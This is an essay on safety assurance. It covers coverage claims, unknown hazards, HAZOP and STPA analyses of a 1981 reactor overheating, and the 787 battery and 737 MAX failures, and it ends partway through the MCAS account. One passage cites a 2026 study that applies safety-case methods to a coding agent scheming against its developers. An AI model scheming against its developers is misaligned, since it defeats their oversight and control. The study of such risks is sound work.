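# Unknown Unsafe Scenarios and Coverage Claims in Safety Assurance

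## What a coverage claim says

Safety assurance is the engineering work of showing that a system that could hurt people is safe enough to use. Engineers practise it on aircraft, chemical plants, railways and medical devices, and more recently on automated cars and AI systems. They search for ways the system could cause harm, deal with each one they find, and then have to persuade others, usually a regulator or a customer, that they found enough. To do this they make a coverage claim, which is a statement that an analysis, a test suite or a dataset includes enough of what could matter. People can mean quite different things by such a claim.

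### The basic terms

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm when circumstances are unfavourable. An electric kettle heating with no water in it is an example. If it is on a stone worktop with somebody standing by, probably nothing happens, but next to a curtain it may start a fire. Thomas (2013) defined the word in nearly this way in teaching slides on hazard analysis. The IEC, the international standards body for electrical technology, defines it more loosely as a "potential source of harm", which would make the hot water itself a hazard. The narrower definition is more useful to a designer, who can prevent a kettle from heating while empty but can't eliminate the hot water.

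A scenario describes a situation and how it unfolds over time. For example, someone fills a kettle, leaves the lid open, switches it on and goes to answer the door. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, according to the entry *risk* (2013) in Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all the safety measures. Electropedia's *residual risk* (2013) distinguishes the risk that remains after the designer's measures, such as an automatic cut-off, from the risk that remains after the user's, such as keeping the kettle away from the curtain. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of stated conditions under which the makers intend the system to work. For the kettle, that might be indoors, on a level surface, with only water in it.

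Engineers record the results in a hazard log. ASEMS's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022), part of the UK Ministry of Defence's online safety guidance, describes this as a continually updated record of hazards, accidents and the sequences of events that connect them. The kettle maker's log would have an entry for dry heating that notes the cut-off. The engineers use the log and other evidence to build a safety case. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) gives the defence standard's definition: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Since the log is the main source for the argument, a hazard missing from the log will usually be missing from the safety case too.

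### Parts that wear out and designs that are wrong

Most kettles switch off when steam heats a small metal strip, which bends and trips the switch. After some years the strip in one kettle may weaken, so that the kettle keeps boiling, which is a random failure. Nobody can say which kettle will fail or when, but the rate of such failures may be predictable, according to the IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure* entry, and engineers can use it in their calculations.

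If someone leaves the lid open, the steam drifts into the kitchen, the strip stays cool, and the kettle boils dry, even though nothing has broken. Every kettle of that design, new or old, does the same whenever the lid is open, so replacing it with another of the same model would not help. This is a systematic failure, which Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2015) defines as one that consistently occurs under particular conditions and traces to causes such as specification or design. An alternative entry, Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), comes from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, and adds that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the like can eliminate it.

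The line between random and systematic failures is less clear than the definitions suggest. In *Systematic and random error in systems*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Morgan (2018) objected that IEC 61508 ties random hardware failure to physical degradation, and asked how to classify a stray photon that flips a bit in a computer's memory. The distinction still matters for coverage, as the kettle shows. A maker who wants to know how often metal strips weaken can run a thousand kettles until they fail, and running two thousand would give a better estimate. But if the testers always shut the lid, no number of kettles will reveal the flaw. More testing of the same sort helps with random failures, but it can reveal a systematic failure only if the tests include the condition that triggers it.

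Automated cars have made this second problem prominent, because a camera that is working perfectly can still fail to make out a pedestrian against a low sun. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), addresses this kind of harm. Engineers dispute whether a design flaw can have a probability, since the flaw is constant and only the conditions that trigger it vary.

### Three meanings of "covered"

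When engineers call the ways a system could cause harm "covered", they may be making any of these claims:

- A list claim: the analysts examined every item on a stated list.
- A probability claim: the situations they examined make up most of the probability of what will happen in use.
- A completeness claim: they examined every possible way in which the system could cause harm.

In all three, "examined" means only that somebody considered the item and decided what to do about it, and the decision may have been to do nothing.

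Suppose a kettle's maker lists twenty ways in which people boil water (full, half full, refilled while still hot, and so on) and tests them all. The list claim is true, and anyone can check it against the test records. The maker then studies a large sample of households and finds that these twenty uses account for 99.9% of all boils, so the probability claim is also true. But the list doesn't include boiling with the lid open, which happens once in 10,000 boils. If a million customers each boil the kettle a thousand times a year, that makes a billion boils a year, 100,000 of them with the lid open. If one in a thousand of those starts a kitchen fire, there are about a hundred fires a year from a cause missing from the maker's analysis.

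The figures are invented, but two features of the arithmetic are general. First, the chance that a rare event happens somewhere grows with the number of systems in use. *Black Swans* (2017), a Norwegian Oil and Gas Association report on risk for the offshore industry, gives the example of an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 on one installation, which comes to about 1 in 100 across a hundred installations. Second, a probability claim weights situations by how often they occur, regardless of how much harm they do. Once the maker has fixed the problems found in the twenty tests, most of the remaining harm may well come from the untested 0.1%.

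A completeness claim isn't just a stronger version of the probability claim, either. A maker who had somehow examined every route to harm might still have covered little of the probability of what happens in use, because they ignored many ordinary, harmless boils.

Unlike the list claim, the probability claim needs an operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the inputs and situations that the system meets. The maker's 99.9% came from households in one country. If the maker starts selling kettles where people use them to heat soup, the number no longer applies, although every test record is still accurate. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association makes this dependence explicit by writing a probability as P(A|K), the probability of an event A given background knowledge K. In its example, someone who has inspected an ordinary coin gives heads a probability of 0.5, and so do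 most people asked about a coin they have never seen, but the two figures rest on very different knowledge. Similarly, 99.9% looks the same in a safety case whether it came from a good survey or a guess.

Even standard safety vocabulary can imply a completeness claim. Electropedia (2017) defines *systematic failure integrity*, a term from a railway standard, as the degree to which a system is free from "unidentified hazardous errors" and their causes. Anyone who claims a high degree of it is making a claim about errors that, by definition, nobody has found.

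### Three kinds of unknown

An unknown unsafe scenario is one that would lead to harm and that the developers have not identified. They may have missed it for different reasons. Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, distinguished three kinds of surprise: events unknown to everyone, events unknown to the analysts but known to others, and events the analysts judged too improbable to worry about.

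The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association, which worked with Aven, explains the scheme with a container from which people drink water every day. One day a man drinks from it and the liquid turns out to be poisonous. Specialists elsewhere may have known that this liquid could get into the container, while his analysts, who had limited knowledge of the subject, overlooked it. Or his analysts may have considered it and ruled it out with a physical argument whose conditions did not hold. The report's example of an event that nobody anywhere had thought of is a new type of virus.

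John is equally poisoned in each case, but the remedies differ. If someone imagined the hazard and dismissed it, there should be a record. ASEMS tells engineers never to delete a hazard from the log, only to close it as "out of scope" or "not considered credible" and write down why, so that a later reviewer can challenge the reasoning. If the hazard was known only outside the team, a specialist or another company's accident reports might have revealed it. If nobody has imagined the hazard, there is no log entry to reopen or expert to consult, so engineers can only rely on protection that works whatever the cause, such as a fire blanket in the kitchen, and watch for odd events once the system is in use.

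Haugen and Vinnem (2015), in *Perspectives on risk and the unforeseen*, objected to using "black swan" for all three. They would reserve the term for events unknown to everyone, because they think the wider use leads to poor risk management. Under the wider use, a firm that ignored a hazard familiar to the rest of its industry could describe the resulting accident as unforeseeable. Their objection is to the label and doesn't affect the differences between the three kinds of ignorance.

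Those differences are not always sharp. According to the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association, experts believed until about 1960 that natural gas could not explode in the open air. Their experiments supported this but used too little gas, and later trials with larger quantities showed that all hydrocarbon gases can explode outdoors. An analyst who closed that entry as "not considered credible" in 1955 would have imagined the hazard and dismissed it in line with all the relevant science, so it is hard to say whether the hazard was known.

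### Why completeness needs an assumption

People seem to be bad at noticing what is missing when they review a finished list. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which students saw a fault tree, a branching diagram of causes, for a car that won't start. One group saw six main branches plus "all other problems", and attributed 7.8% of failures to "other". A second group saw the same tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. If they had noticed the gap, their figure for "other" should have risen to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14.0%. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience on average did somewhat better, attributing 21.5% to "other" where the full tree implied 44.1%. In a follow-up, people who saw a tree with branches missing also judged a car less likely to fail to start.

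Only 29 students and 16 mechanics saw the pruned tree, and judging someone else's diagram is different from building one's own in a team that argues about it for days, so the size of the effect may not carry over to professional hazard analysis. Better attention would not solve the whole problem, because part of it is logical.

Any analysis starts from a description of the system. Suppose a description of a kettle lists the heating element, switch, lid, water and worktop, and a procedure considers what happens when each of them goes wrong. The description omits the cord, so the procedure misses the case where a toddler pulls on it. A second kettle fits the same description but has no cord, and the procedure produces the same list for both. A claim that this list is complete could be true of the cordless kettle but is false of the first. The claim therefore depends on the assumption that nothing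 outside the description matters, which the procedure cannot check and somebody has to supply from elsewhere. Adding the cord to the description would cover this case, but a completeness claim would still need the same assumption about anything else left out.

More data doesn't necessarily reveal what a model leaves out. In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023), Gansch and Adee, two engineers at Bosch, imagine astronomers who believe that their universe holds exactly two planets. Each new observation sharpens their estimates of where those planets will be. If a third planet exists, their model omits it entirely rather than giving it a low probability, and they have no reason to suspect it until the other two begin to move in ways that the model cannot explain. Gansch and Adee call this ontological uncertainty and conclude that developers of automated vehicles can never completely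 ignore it. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) also uses the word "ontological" to classify defeaters, which are doubts that undermine the argument in a safety case. Its ontological defeaters include risks that nobody has yet identified.

Ladkin (2005), in *Ontological Analysis*, puts the difficulty as two questions: "Have you thought of everything?" and "If yes, how do you know?" He holds that common methods cannot answer them, including HAZOP, in which a team works through deviations from the intended design, and FMEA, which goes through the ways each component can fail. But he does not accept that completeness is impossible. In *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?* (Ladkin, 2016), he recommends that analysts state an objective criterion, show that they have found every hazard that meets it, and then ask what it leaves out. The criterion can be a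 vocabulary. Analysts list all the objects in the system, their properties and the relations between them, and then find every hazard they can express in those terms.

This seems right. It replaces an unqualified claim of completeness with a claim about a list whose boundary is written down, so a critic can ask about the cord. It does not show that the vocabulary is adequate. Ladkin himself mentions a hazard analysis in a textbook by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. Daniel Jackson used formal methods and found that the analysis was incomplete, and a third analyst, using Ladkin's approach, then found features that Jackson had missed. Ladkin tells the story in favour of his method, but it also suggests that a fourth analyst might have found more.

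Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017), in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, agree that HAZOP and FMEA do not guarantee completeness, and argue that only a system approach can provide it. The argument about the two kettles applies to this claim too, unless they mean completeness relative to a chosen description of the system. *Reducing unknown risk*, a review of industrial accident research, found a significant gap between the accidents that companies foresee and the major accidents that occur, and concluded that hazard identification is never finished.

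The system as well as the method determines which of the three claims an analyst can support, and on what assumptions. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) applied safety-case methods to two AI cases, a coding agent that schemes against its developers and a future superintelligence. The routes to harm were easier to enumerate for the coding agent. Nobody has yet built the superintelligence, so an analyst has no finished design to describe.

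## How HAZOP and STPA search for hazards

HAZOP and STPA are procedures for finding hazards by working through a description of a system in a fixed order. HAZOP (hazard and operability study) comes from the chemical industry. The British company ICI pioneered it, according to Lihou (1990) in *The Role of Hazops in Getting It Right First Time*, and study leaders have since adapted it for other firms, including some in the offshore and water industries. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is newer. Its creator, Leveson (2026), reports in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that engineers use it widely in aviation, defence and the car industry but less in chemical plants, where HAZOP is still common.

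People credit these methods with completeness mainly because they follow a fixed order, and a team that has gone through every item seems to have missed nothing. A chemical reactor that overheated more than forty years ago is a good test of that belief, because engineers had carried out something like a HAZOP on the plant.

### The reactor that overheated

Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at ICI, described the accident in an October 1981 company newsletter, which the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) has since put online as *Black Boxes and Accident Investigations*. The accident happened at another company, in a computer-controlled batch reactor. Vapour rose from the reactor into a reflux condenser, where cooling water carried heat away and turned the vapour back into liquid, which ran back down. After the catalyst went in, the reactor needed more cooling, so the computer would increase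 the flow of water.

The computer was also programmed to respond to any fault by leaving every control where it was and sounding an alarm. One day it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. The catalyst had just been added and the water flow had only begun to rise, so the computer held the flow at a low rate. By the time the operators had established that the oil level was normal, the reactor had overheated, the relief valve had lifted, and the contents had escaped into the atmosphere.

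The rule of holding settings still is probably cautious on a plant that runs steadily, since settings that were safe a minute ago are likely to be safe now. But in a batch process the settings have to change as the reaction proceeds, and holding them still can be the most dangerous option. Kletz objected to blanket instructions of this kind and wanted engineers to consider every fault separately, in every operating mode.

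Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) presents this as an accident in which no component failed and the software worked as specified. Kletz's account doesn't quite fit that description, because Leveson defines failure as a component not performing its intended function, and a sensor that reports low oil in a full gearbox isn't performing its function. But Leveson's larger point still holds, because a true alarm at the same moment would also have kept the cooling water flow from changing. A more reliable sensor would have made the accident less likely but left the design flaw in place.

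Two older methods start from failures. To build a fault tree, analysts take one unwanted event, here the overheated reactor, and work back through the combinations of causes that could produce it. If they can estimate the probability of each basic cause, they can calculate the probability of the unwanted event. In an FMEA (failure modes and effects analysis), they work forwards, listing the ways each component could fail and what would follow. For the oil sensor, an entry might read "false low reading: computer sounds alarm and holds all outputs". That entry describes most of the sequence that leads to the accident, but an analyst could write it only if they knew the computer's rule.

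### A HAZOP of the reactor

A HAZOP team usually includes people who designed the plant, people who will run it, and a leader who keeps the discussion in order. Starting from the engineering drawings, they divide the plant into nodes, which are sections small enough to discuss separately, such as one pipe or one vessel. For each node they write down the design intent, or what that section is supposed to do. They then combine each parameter, such as flow, temperature or pressure, with a short list of guide words: no, more, less, reverse, other than. Every combination that makes sense is a deviation, such as "no flow" or "more pressure". The team records the deviation's possible causes, its consequences and the existing safeguards. If the safeguards look too weak, the team assigns someone to address the problem.

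Suppose the node is the cooling-water line to the condenser, and the intent is "raise the flow from low to full once the catalyst is in". A worksheet for it might include these rows, which are invented but typical:

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible causes | Consequences | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No water flows | Pump stops; valve shut | Reactor overheats quickly | Temperature alarm; relief valve |
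| Less | Flow stays low after the catalyst goes in | Valve sticks; strainer clogs | Reactor overheats | Temperature alarm; relief valve |
| More | Too much water flows | Valve opens too far | Reaction slows; batch spoils | Operator checks |
| Reverse | Water runs backwards | Supply pressure drops | Condenser cools poorly | Non-return valve |
| Other than | Something other than water is in the line | Air enters during maintenance | Condenser cools poorly | Venting procedure |

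The accident is in the "less" row. Any competent team would get that far, because "less flow" is one of the first deviations anybody considers for a cooling line. But the row lacks the cause that mattered, the computer holding the valve where it stood because of an alarm about something else. Kletz thought the real study had missed this cause because the people doing it knew too little about how the computer worked and regarded it as a "black box", a device that would do what they wanted without anyone needing to know how.

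The safeguards column could also have misled them. The relief valve opened and let the pressure out, but the discharge through the valve was the accident. A team mainly worried about the vessel bursting could have written "relief valve" in the column without considering the discharge as a hazard.

A HAZOP team might also have caught the problem by starting at the gearbox, since "less oil" is a deviation too. Its obvious consequence is a damaged gearbox, but if someone had asked what the computer would do on receiving the low-oil signal, the team would have learned that it would freeze everything, and would then have asked whether there was ever a bad time to do that. Kletz proposed essentially this remedy. For every possible deviation, including the loss of an input or output signal, the team should find out exactly what the computer will do and what will follow. If the result is dangerous,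 they should consider different instructions for the computer or an independent back-up.

This is good advice, but following it takes a lot of work. If a plant has 50 signals that can raise an alarm and a batch has eight stages, the team has 400 cases to consider, not counting those where two alarms occur at once. Engineers later proposed versions of HAZOP for computer-controlled plants, sometimes called Chazop, and Kletz and his co-authors described several of them in *Computer Control and Human Error*.

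### An STPA of the reactor

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) starts from the idea that parts can interact dangerously even when they all work as specified. Analysts using STPA therefore treat safety as keeping the system's behaviour within limits, and look for ways its human or automated controllers could let it exceed those limits. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) describes four steps, which are roughly to identify the losses to prevent, model the system, identify the behaviour to prevent, and work out how that behaviour could occur.

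The analysts first name the losses, such as injury to people or a release of chemicals, and the hazards that could lead to them. They also decide where the system ends and its environment begins. In her teaching slides *Applying Systems Thinking to Safety Requirements*, Leveson gives the hazard for a reactor of this type as catalyst in the reactor when no water is flowing through the condenser.

Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of the controllers, the commands they give, the things they control, and the feedback that comes back. A controller can be a computer, an operator or a manager. Each has a process model and some way of deciding what to do. A person's process model is what they believe about the current state of the plant, and a computer's is the values stored in its variables. In a simple version for the reactor, the operators start and stop the process, and the computer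 opens and closes a water valve and a catalyst valve.

The third step is to look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard because a controller gives them, fails to give them, gives them at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies them for the wrong duration. Leveson's slides include a table for the two valves, which comes to this:

| Command | Unsafe if not given | Unsafe if given | Unsafe timing or order | Unsafe duration |
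|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open water valve | When the catalyst valve is open | | More than X seconds after the catalyst valve opens | Stops before the valve is fully open |
| Close water valve | | While the catalyst valve is open | Before the catalyst valve closes | |
| Open catalyst valve | | When the water valve is not open | More than X seconds before the water valve opens | |
| Close catalyst valve | When the water valve is closed | | More than X seconds after the water valve closes | Stops before the valve is fully closed |

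The top right-hand cell covers the accident, in which the computer started to increase the water and stopped before it had finished. The table can leave out gearboxes and alarms because at this stage nobody has asked why the computer might stop early.

Analysts address that question in the last step, when they construct loss scenarios. They ask what could lead a controller to give an unsafe command and why a plant might not carry out a safe one. Leveson's slides list general causes to consider, including missing or delayed feedback, a flawed control algorithm, a wrong process model, a valve that doesn't respond, and conflicting commands from another controller. An analyst considering "flawed control algorithm" would find the rule about faults by reading the program or talking to its author. Without doing either, the analyst might write only "software error", which would again treat the program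 as a black box.

Operators are controllers too, so the analysts should ask the same questions about them. The operators could perhaps have increased the cooling by hand, but they were investigating a gearbox. An STPA team might record this as "operator does not increase cooling while the computer is holding its outputs", with the scenario that the alarm draws attention to the oil and not to the water. In another case from Kletz's newsletter, the designers had assumed that the operator would trip the plant at once in a power failure. When the power failed, he watched the computer print a long list of alarms and wondered what to do.

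An advantage of STPA is that analysts can turn an unsafe control action into a requirement before they know what would cause it. Leveson derives the requirement that the water valve must always be fully open before the catalyst valve opens. If the designers had followed this, the cooling would already have been at full flow when the false alarm came, and freezing the controls would have kept it there. But her slides also include a weaker requirement, that the water valve must finish opening no more than X seconds after the catalyst valve opens. A programmer who followed only this one could still write the sequence that led to the accident, opening the catalyst valve first and the water valve shortly afterwards, and an alarm could interrupt the sequence between the two steps.

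The wording of the hazard also matters. In Kletz's reactor, some water flowed through the condenser the whole time, but too little. Someone who read Leveson's hazard literally, as catalyst with no water flowing, could conclude that the accident didn't count. Her table includes the partly open valve anyway, presumably because she was thinking about the condenser's purpose. It also helped that safety engineers already knew the accident well, so the example explains the method well but doesn't test whether analysts would have foreseen the problem.

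A HAZOP team can also respond to "less flow" without knowing the cause, for instance by adding an independent device that opens the water valve fully when the reactor gets too hot. The more important difference is that STPA analysts include the computer in their diagram from the second step and have to explain its decisions, while a team doing a HAZOP of pipes and vessels considers it only if someone thinks of it as a cause.

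### Which parts are exhaustive

Someone who wanted to argue that HAZOP finds every hazard would need four premises:

- Every accident involves some part of the plant departing from its design intent.
- The team has listed every part, with every relevant parameter and the right intent.
- The guide words include every possible departure from an intent.
- For each departure, the team has found all the important causes and consequences.

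The premise about guide words is the strongest, and for quantities it is true. If the intended flow at some moment is 10 litres a second, the actual flow must be below zero ("reverse"), zero ("no"), between zero and 10 ("less"), exactly 10 ("as intended") or above 10 ("more"). For things that aren't quantities, such as what is in the pipe, "other than" includes everything the designers did not intend. That makes the list exhaustive by definition, but it gives the team little help in thinking of air, oil, or whatever else might get in.

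Even for quantities, the guarantee depends on how the team states the intent. The flow in Kletz's reactor was at a value that had been correct a minute earlier. If the worksheet gives the intended flow as a schedule, low before the catalyst and full afterwards, the accident is a case of "less". If it gives a permitted range from low to full, the flow never left that range, so no guide word describes the accident.

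The premise that every accident involves a departure from intent has a similar weakness. The designers intended the computer to freeze its outputs when a fault occurred, and it did. A team that examined the computer as a node, with that rule as the intent, could go through all the guide words and find no deviation. The cooling line did depart from its intent, so the problem shows up at that node. But if the designers had misunderstood the chemistry and specified too little cooling, every node could behave as intended while the reactor overheated.

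The procedure doesn't generate the nodes or the causes either. A team gets its nodes from drawings, and a drawing of the pipework doesn't usually include the rules in a computer program. The team relies on its members' experience to identify causes.

A similar argument for STPA relies on its four categories of unsafe control action. A controller either gives a command or does not, and a command it gives can be wrong in itself, in its timing or order, or in its duration. These categories seem exhaustive for any command on the list, provided that "unsafe if given" includes commands with the wrong content. Leveson includes them in her analysis of a procedure for changing an aircraft's altitude, where she puts climbing at the wrong rate in that category.

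But the categories don't specify the circumstances in which a command would be unsafe. Suppose analysts describe each moment in the reactor by the position of the water valve (closed, partly open or open) and whether the catalyst is in. That gives six situations in which to judge each command. In one of them, the valve is partly open and the catalyst is in, which happens briefly in every batch and looks harmless. If the analysts also record whether an alarm is active, there are twelve situations, including that same one with an alarm. Someone then has to ask what the computer does next. Software can help generate these combinations (the *STPA Primer*, a tutorial on the method, includes a section on automated tools), but it can only combine conditions that someone has thought to include.

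Analysts also have to supply the controllers and commands. If they leave out the maintenance crew, there is no row for a fitter who closes the water valve by hand. The list of general causes is helpful, and analysts can always add to it. For example, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adds prompts for systems that contain AI.

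Leveson and Thomas say that STPA lets engineers identify early the "unknown unknowns" that were previously found only in operation. This is plausible when the information already exists but nobody has put it together. The reactor's programmer knew about the freeze, and the chemists knew that the catalyst required more cooling. A method that makes someone put those two facts in one diagram could well have prevented the accident. The claim is much less plausible for a chemical reaction that nobody knows about, because the reaction would be missing from both the control structure and the HAZOP worksheet.

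### How much the methods find

A method that is incomplete in principle can still find nearly all the hazards that matter. Nobody has a full list of the hazards in a real plant, so researchers have to measure how much a method finds against a substitute, such as the accidents that actually happened or the results of another method. Suokas wrote in his dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, that critics were increasingly complaining about omissions, while empirical evaluations were still quite uncommon.

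Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, used 51 descriptions of accidents and disturbances from seven Finnish process plants and 18 from a data bank. For each event, they judged whether analysts applying the methods across the whole plant would have identified the contributing factors. Besides HAZOP and FMEA, they considered action error analysis, which concerns mistakes in carrying out tasks, and MORT, a tree-shaped checklist that concentrates on management.

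They put the overall validity at 0.55, meaning roughly that they expected the methods to identify 55% of the contributing factors. The figure was 0.66 for physical parts of the plant, 0.49 for human actions, and 0.33 for management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and misdiagnosis of the state of the process were the hardest to identify. Kletz's reactor had at least two of these, a badly designed rule and a false belief about the oil.

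These numbers are rough and probably biased in both directions. Suokas and Pyy judged what the four methods would have found, with the accident report in front of them, instead of running the methods. In hindsight, it is easy to believe that a team would have thought of something. But the sample leaves out hazards that designers had already found and removed, since those do not cause accidents, and this makes the methods look worse. I would not be surprised if the true figure were well above or below 0.55.

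 The ordering seems more trustworthy than the levels, because both biases apply to all three groups of factors.

The claims for STPA are much stronger. Leveson and Thomas write that in every evaluation against older methods, analysts using STPA found all the scenarios that the others found and many more, at lower cost. They cite presentations at MIT's own workshops on the method. A count of scenarios is also a poor measure, because it depends on how finely analysts divide them. The table for the two valves, for example, lists the same event twice, once as opening the water valve more than X seconds after the catalyst valve and once as opening the catalyst valve more than X seconds before the water valve.

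Leveson's 2026 paper is more cautious. She says that very few scientific comparisons of STPA with HAZOP exist, that many published ones use very simple systems, and that their STPA teams are often inexperienced and do the analysis badly. She considers the best comparison to be the one by Jamal and colleagues (2022), which covers the part of a fertiliser plant that removes carbon dioxide. A qualified HAZOP team had analysed this part before the plant opened and produced 436 actions, but had not identified that a valve supplying seal gas needed to close whenever another unit, the methanator, shut down. The missing requirement later contributed to a hydrogen fire.

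Jamal and colleagues had a separate team apply STPA to the same system. That team did not know about the incident and used only the general design information available before the plant opened. Each team had members with more than a decade of experience in its method. Both teams identified physical problems such as a blocked valve, but the researchers concluded that the HAZOP had important gaps compared with the STPA.

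This is a much better design than asking students to analyse a toy system, and the flaw is very similar to the one in Kletz's reactor. In both, an event in one part of the plant called for a particular response in another. But the researchers picked a plant where a HAZOP had already missed the most important flaw, so on that flaw STPA could only do as well or better. A fair test would also include plants where an STPA was done first and missed the cause of an accident. Each method also had only one team, so the effect of the method can't be separated from the effect of the team. Leveson is right that a weak team can make STPA look bad, but the same reasoning applies to good results from a strong team.

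### When analysts disagree

The results depend heavily on who does the analysis, which is itself a problem. If two qualified teams can follow the same procedure on the same drawings and produce different lists of hazards, at least one list is incomplete, and a regulator who sees only one can't tell whether it is complete. In Ladkin's account of a textbook hazard analysis, each new analyst found something the previous one had missed. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), a position paper on software with machine-learning components, names heavy dependence on very experienced experts as one of the main obstacles to hazard analysis. It proposes that language models do part of a modified STPA while people check the critical steps.

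Defenders of these methods can reply that judgement is unavoidable and that a structured method at least records it. If an experienced engineer looks over a design and declares it safe, others have little to check. A HAZOP worksheet lists the nodes, intents, deviations and causes that the team considered. A reviewer who knows about computers can see that every cause in the "less flow" row is mechanical and ask what the software does. If the team and its reviewer disagree, they can trace the disagreement to a specific row.

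This is a good reason to use the methods even if none of them is complete, but it applies better to some omissions than others. Anyone can see a blank cell in the table of commands and ask whether it is deliberate. If analysts leave out a command altogether, the table has no row for it and so no blank to see. A reviewer reading such a table is in the same position as the mechanics who failed to notice whole branches missing from a fault tree. At the fertiliser plant, independent reviewers checked all the HAZOP results for omissions, and they missed the seal gas valve too.

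## Accidents whose hazard was missing from the approved analysis

Reviewers have missed gaps in systems other than the fertiliser plant. US regulators approved the Boeing 787 and the 737 MAX, California allowed Cruise to run driverless cars, and the RAF's Nimrod patrol aircraft had a recently written safety case. Accidents then exposed something that the safety work for each had left out or got wrong.

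### The Boeing 787 battery

The 787 carries two large lithium-ion batteries of the same model, each with eight cells. The main danger is thermal runaway, in which a hot cell sets off reactions that make it hotter. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, wrote special conditions for these batteries. One condition required a design that ruled out self-sustaining, uncontrolled rises in temperature or pressure.

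The NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), a report by the US accident investigation agency, describes two battery hazards that Boeing listed in its risk assessment. Venting with fire was "catastrophic", so its probability had to be below one in a billion per flight hour. Venting without fire was "hazardous", with a limit of one in 10 million. Boeing concluded that only overcharging could start a fire. It listed a short circuit inside a cell only as a cause of venting without fire.

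That conclusion depended heavily on one test. In November 2006 the battery's manufacturer, GS Yuasa, drove a steel nail through one cell of a charged battery. The cell gave off smoke and the neighbouring cells warmed up but did not vent, so Boeing inferred that a short circuit would affect only the cell where it began. To estimate how often cells would vent, GS Yuasa used its record of about 14,000 similar cells in industrial equipment, none of which had vented. From this record, Boeing estimated about one venting in 10 million flight hours.

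On 7 January 2013, cleaners on a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston noticed smoke, and a mechanic found flames at one of the batteries. One of its eight cells had short-circuited and gone into thermal runaway, which spread to the other seven. The passengers had already left, and the only injury was a minor one to a firefighter. Nine days later, the other battery, the main one, vented on an All Nippon Airways 787 in flight, and the crew made an emergency landing. The world's 787s had flown less than 52,000 hours in total. At Boeing's predicted rate, about 0.005 ventings would have been expected in that time.

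American and Japanese investigators then repeated the nail test under different conditions. A battery installed on the aircraft has a grounded case, meaning one with an electrical connection to the airframe, and GS Yuasa's test battery did not. The later results were these:

| Battery case | Temperature | Did the runaway spread? |
|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded | 30°C | No |
| Ungrounded | 70°C | Yes |
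| Grounded | 30°C | Yes |
| Grounded | 70°C | Yes |

GS Yuasa had run its test only once, on an early version of the battery, ungrounded and at a normal in-flight temperature of about 10 to 15°C. Those conditions are closest to the one row where nothing spread. These tests are too few to separate the effects of heat and grounding from luck, but they show that the original result didn't hold in general.

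Several sets of reviewers missed this, including FAA engineers and Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA. The NTSB attributes this to Boeing's safety assessment, which did not state its assumption that thermal runaway would stay in one cell. The assessment described a short circuit with fairly mild consequences and did not indicate that this conclusion depended on one nail-penetration test. No document linked each special condition to the hazards, assumptions and tests that were meant to satisfy it. The NTSB thinks that with such a document, reviewers would probably have noticed that no certification test put a cell into thermal runaway to observe the effects.

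A laboratory accident may have added to the confidence that runaway would not spread between cells. In July 2009, during a test of something else, a battery charged too fast and one cell vented without affecting the others. A Boeing representative later cited the event at a hearing as part of the evidence for that view. The NTSB objected that the test was not designed to examine whether runaway would spread.

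Boeing's redesign improved the insulation between cells and added a steel enclosure with a duct to the outside of the aircraft. The enclosure is the more interesting change because it should contain a burning battery even if nobody has listed the cause of the fire.

### MCAS on the 737 MAX

Boeing's analysts did list the hazard that brought down two 737 MAX aircraft. The MAX's engines were larger than the previous 737's and tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which moved the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to bring the nose down. A high reading from either of two angle sensors could activate it.

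Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS moved the stabiliser when it shouldn't, up to the maximum movement it could command. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, written while the accident investigations were under way, reports that Boeing rated this "major", one level below "hazardous" and two below "catastrophic". Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise the movement and counter it at once. If it continued, they would follow the runaway stabiliser procedure, which includes cutting off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser.

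Boeing used a simulator to test how pilots responded to unintended stabiliser movement. Its engineers moved the stabiliser directly, without simulating a cause, so the pilots had only one problem to diagnose. On a real aircraft, a false reading from an angle-of-attack sensor would also set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the captain's and first officer's airspeeds and altitudes disagreed.

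On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The stick shaker went off at take-off, and MCAS later pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push until the last few, which they did not fully correct. All 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, a similar false reading affected Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. That crew seem to have used the cutoff switches, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim, and the data suggest the switches were on again shortly before the final dive. All 157 people on board died.

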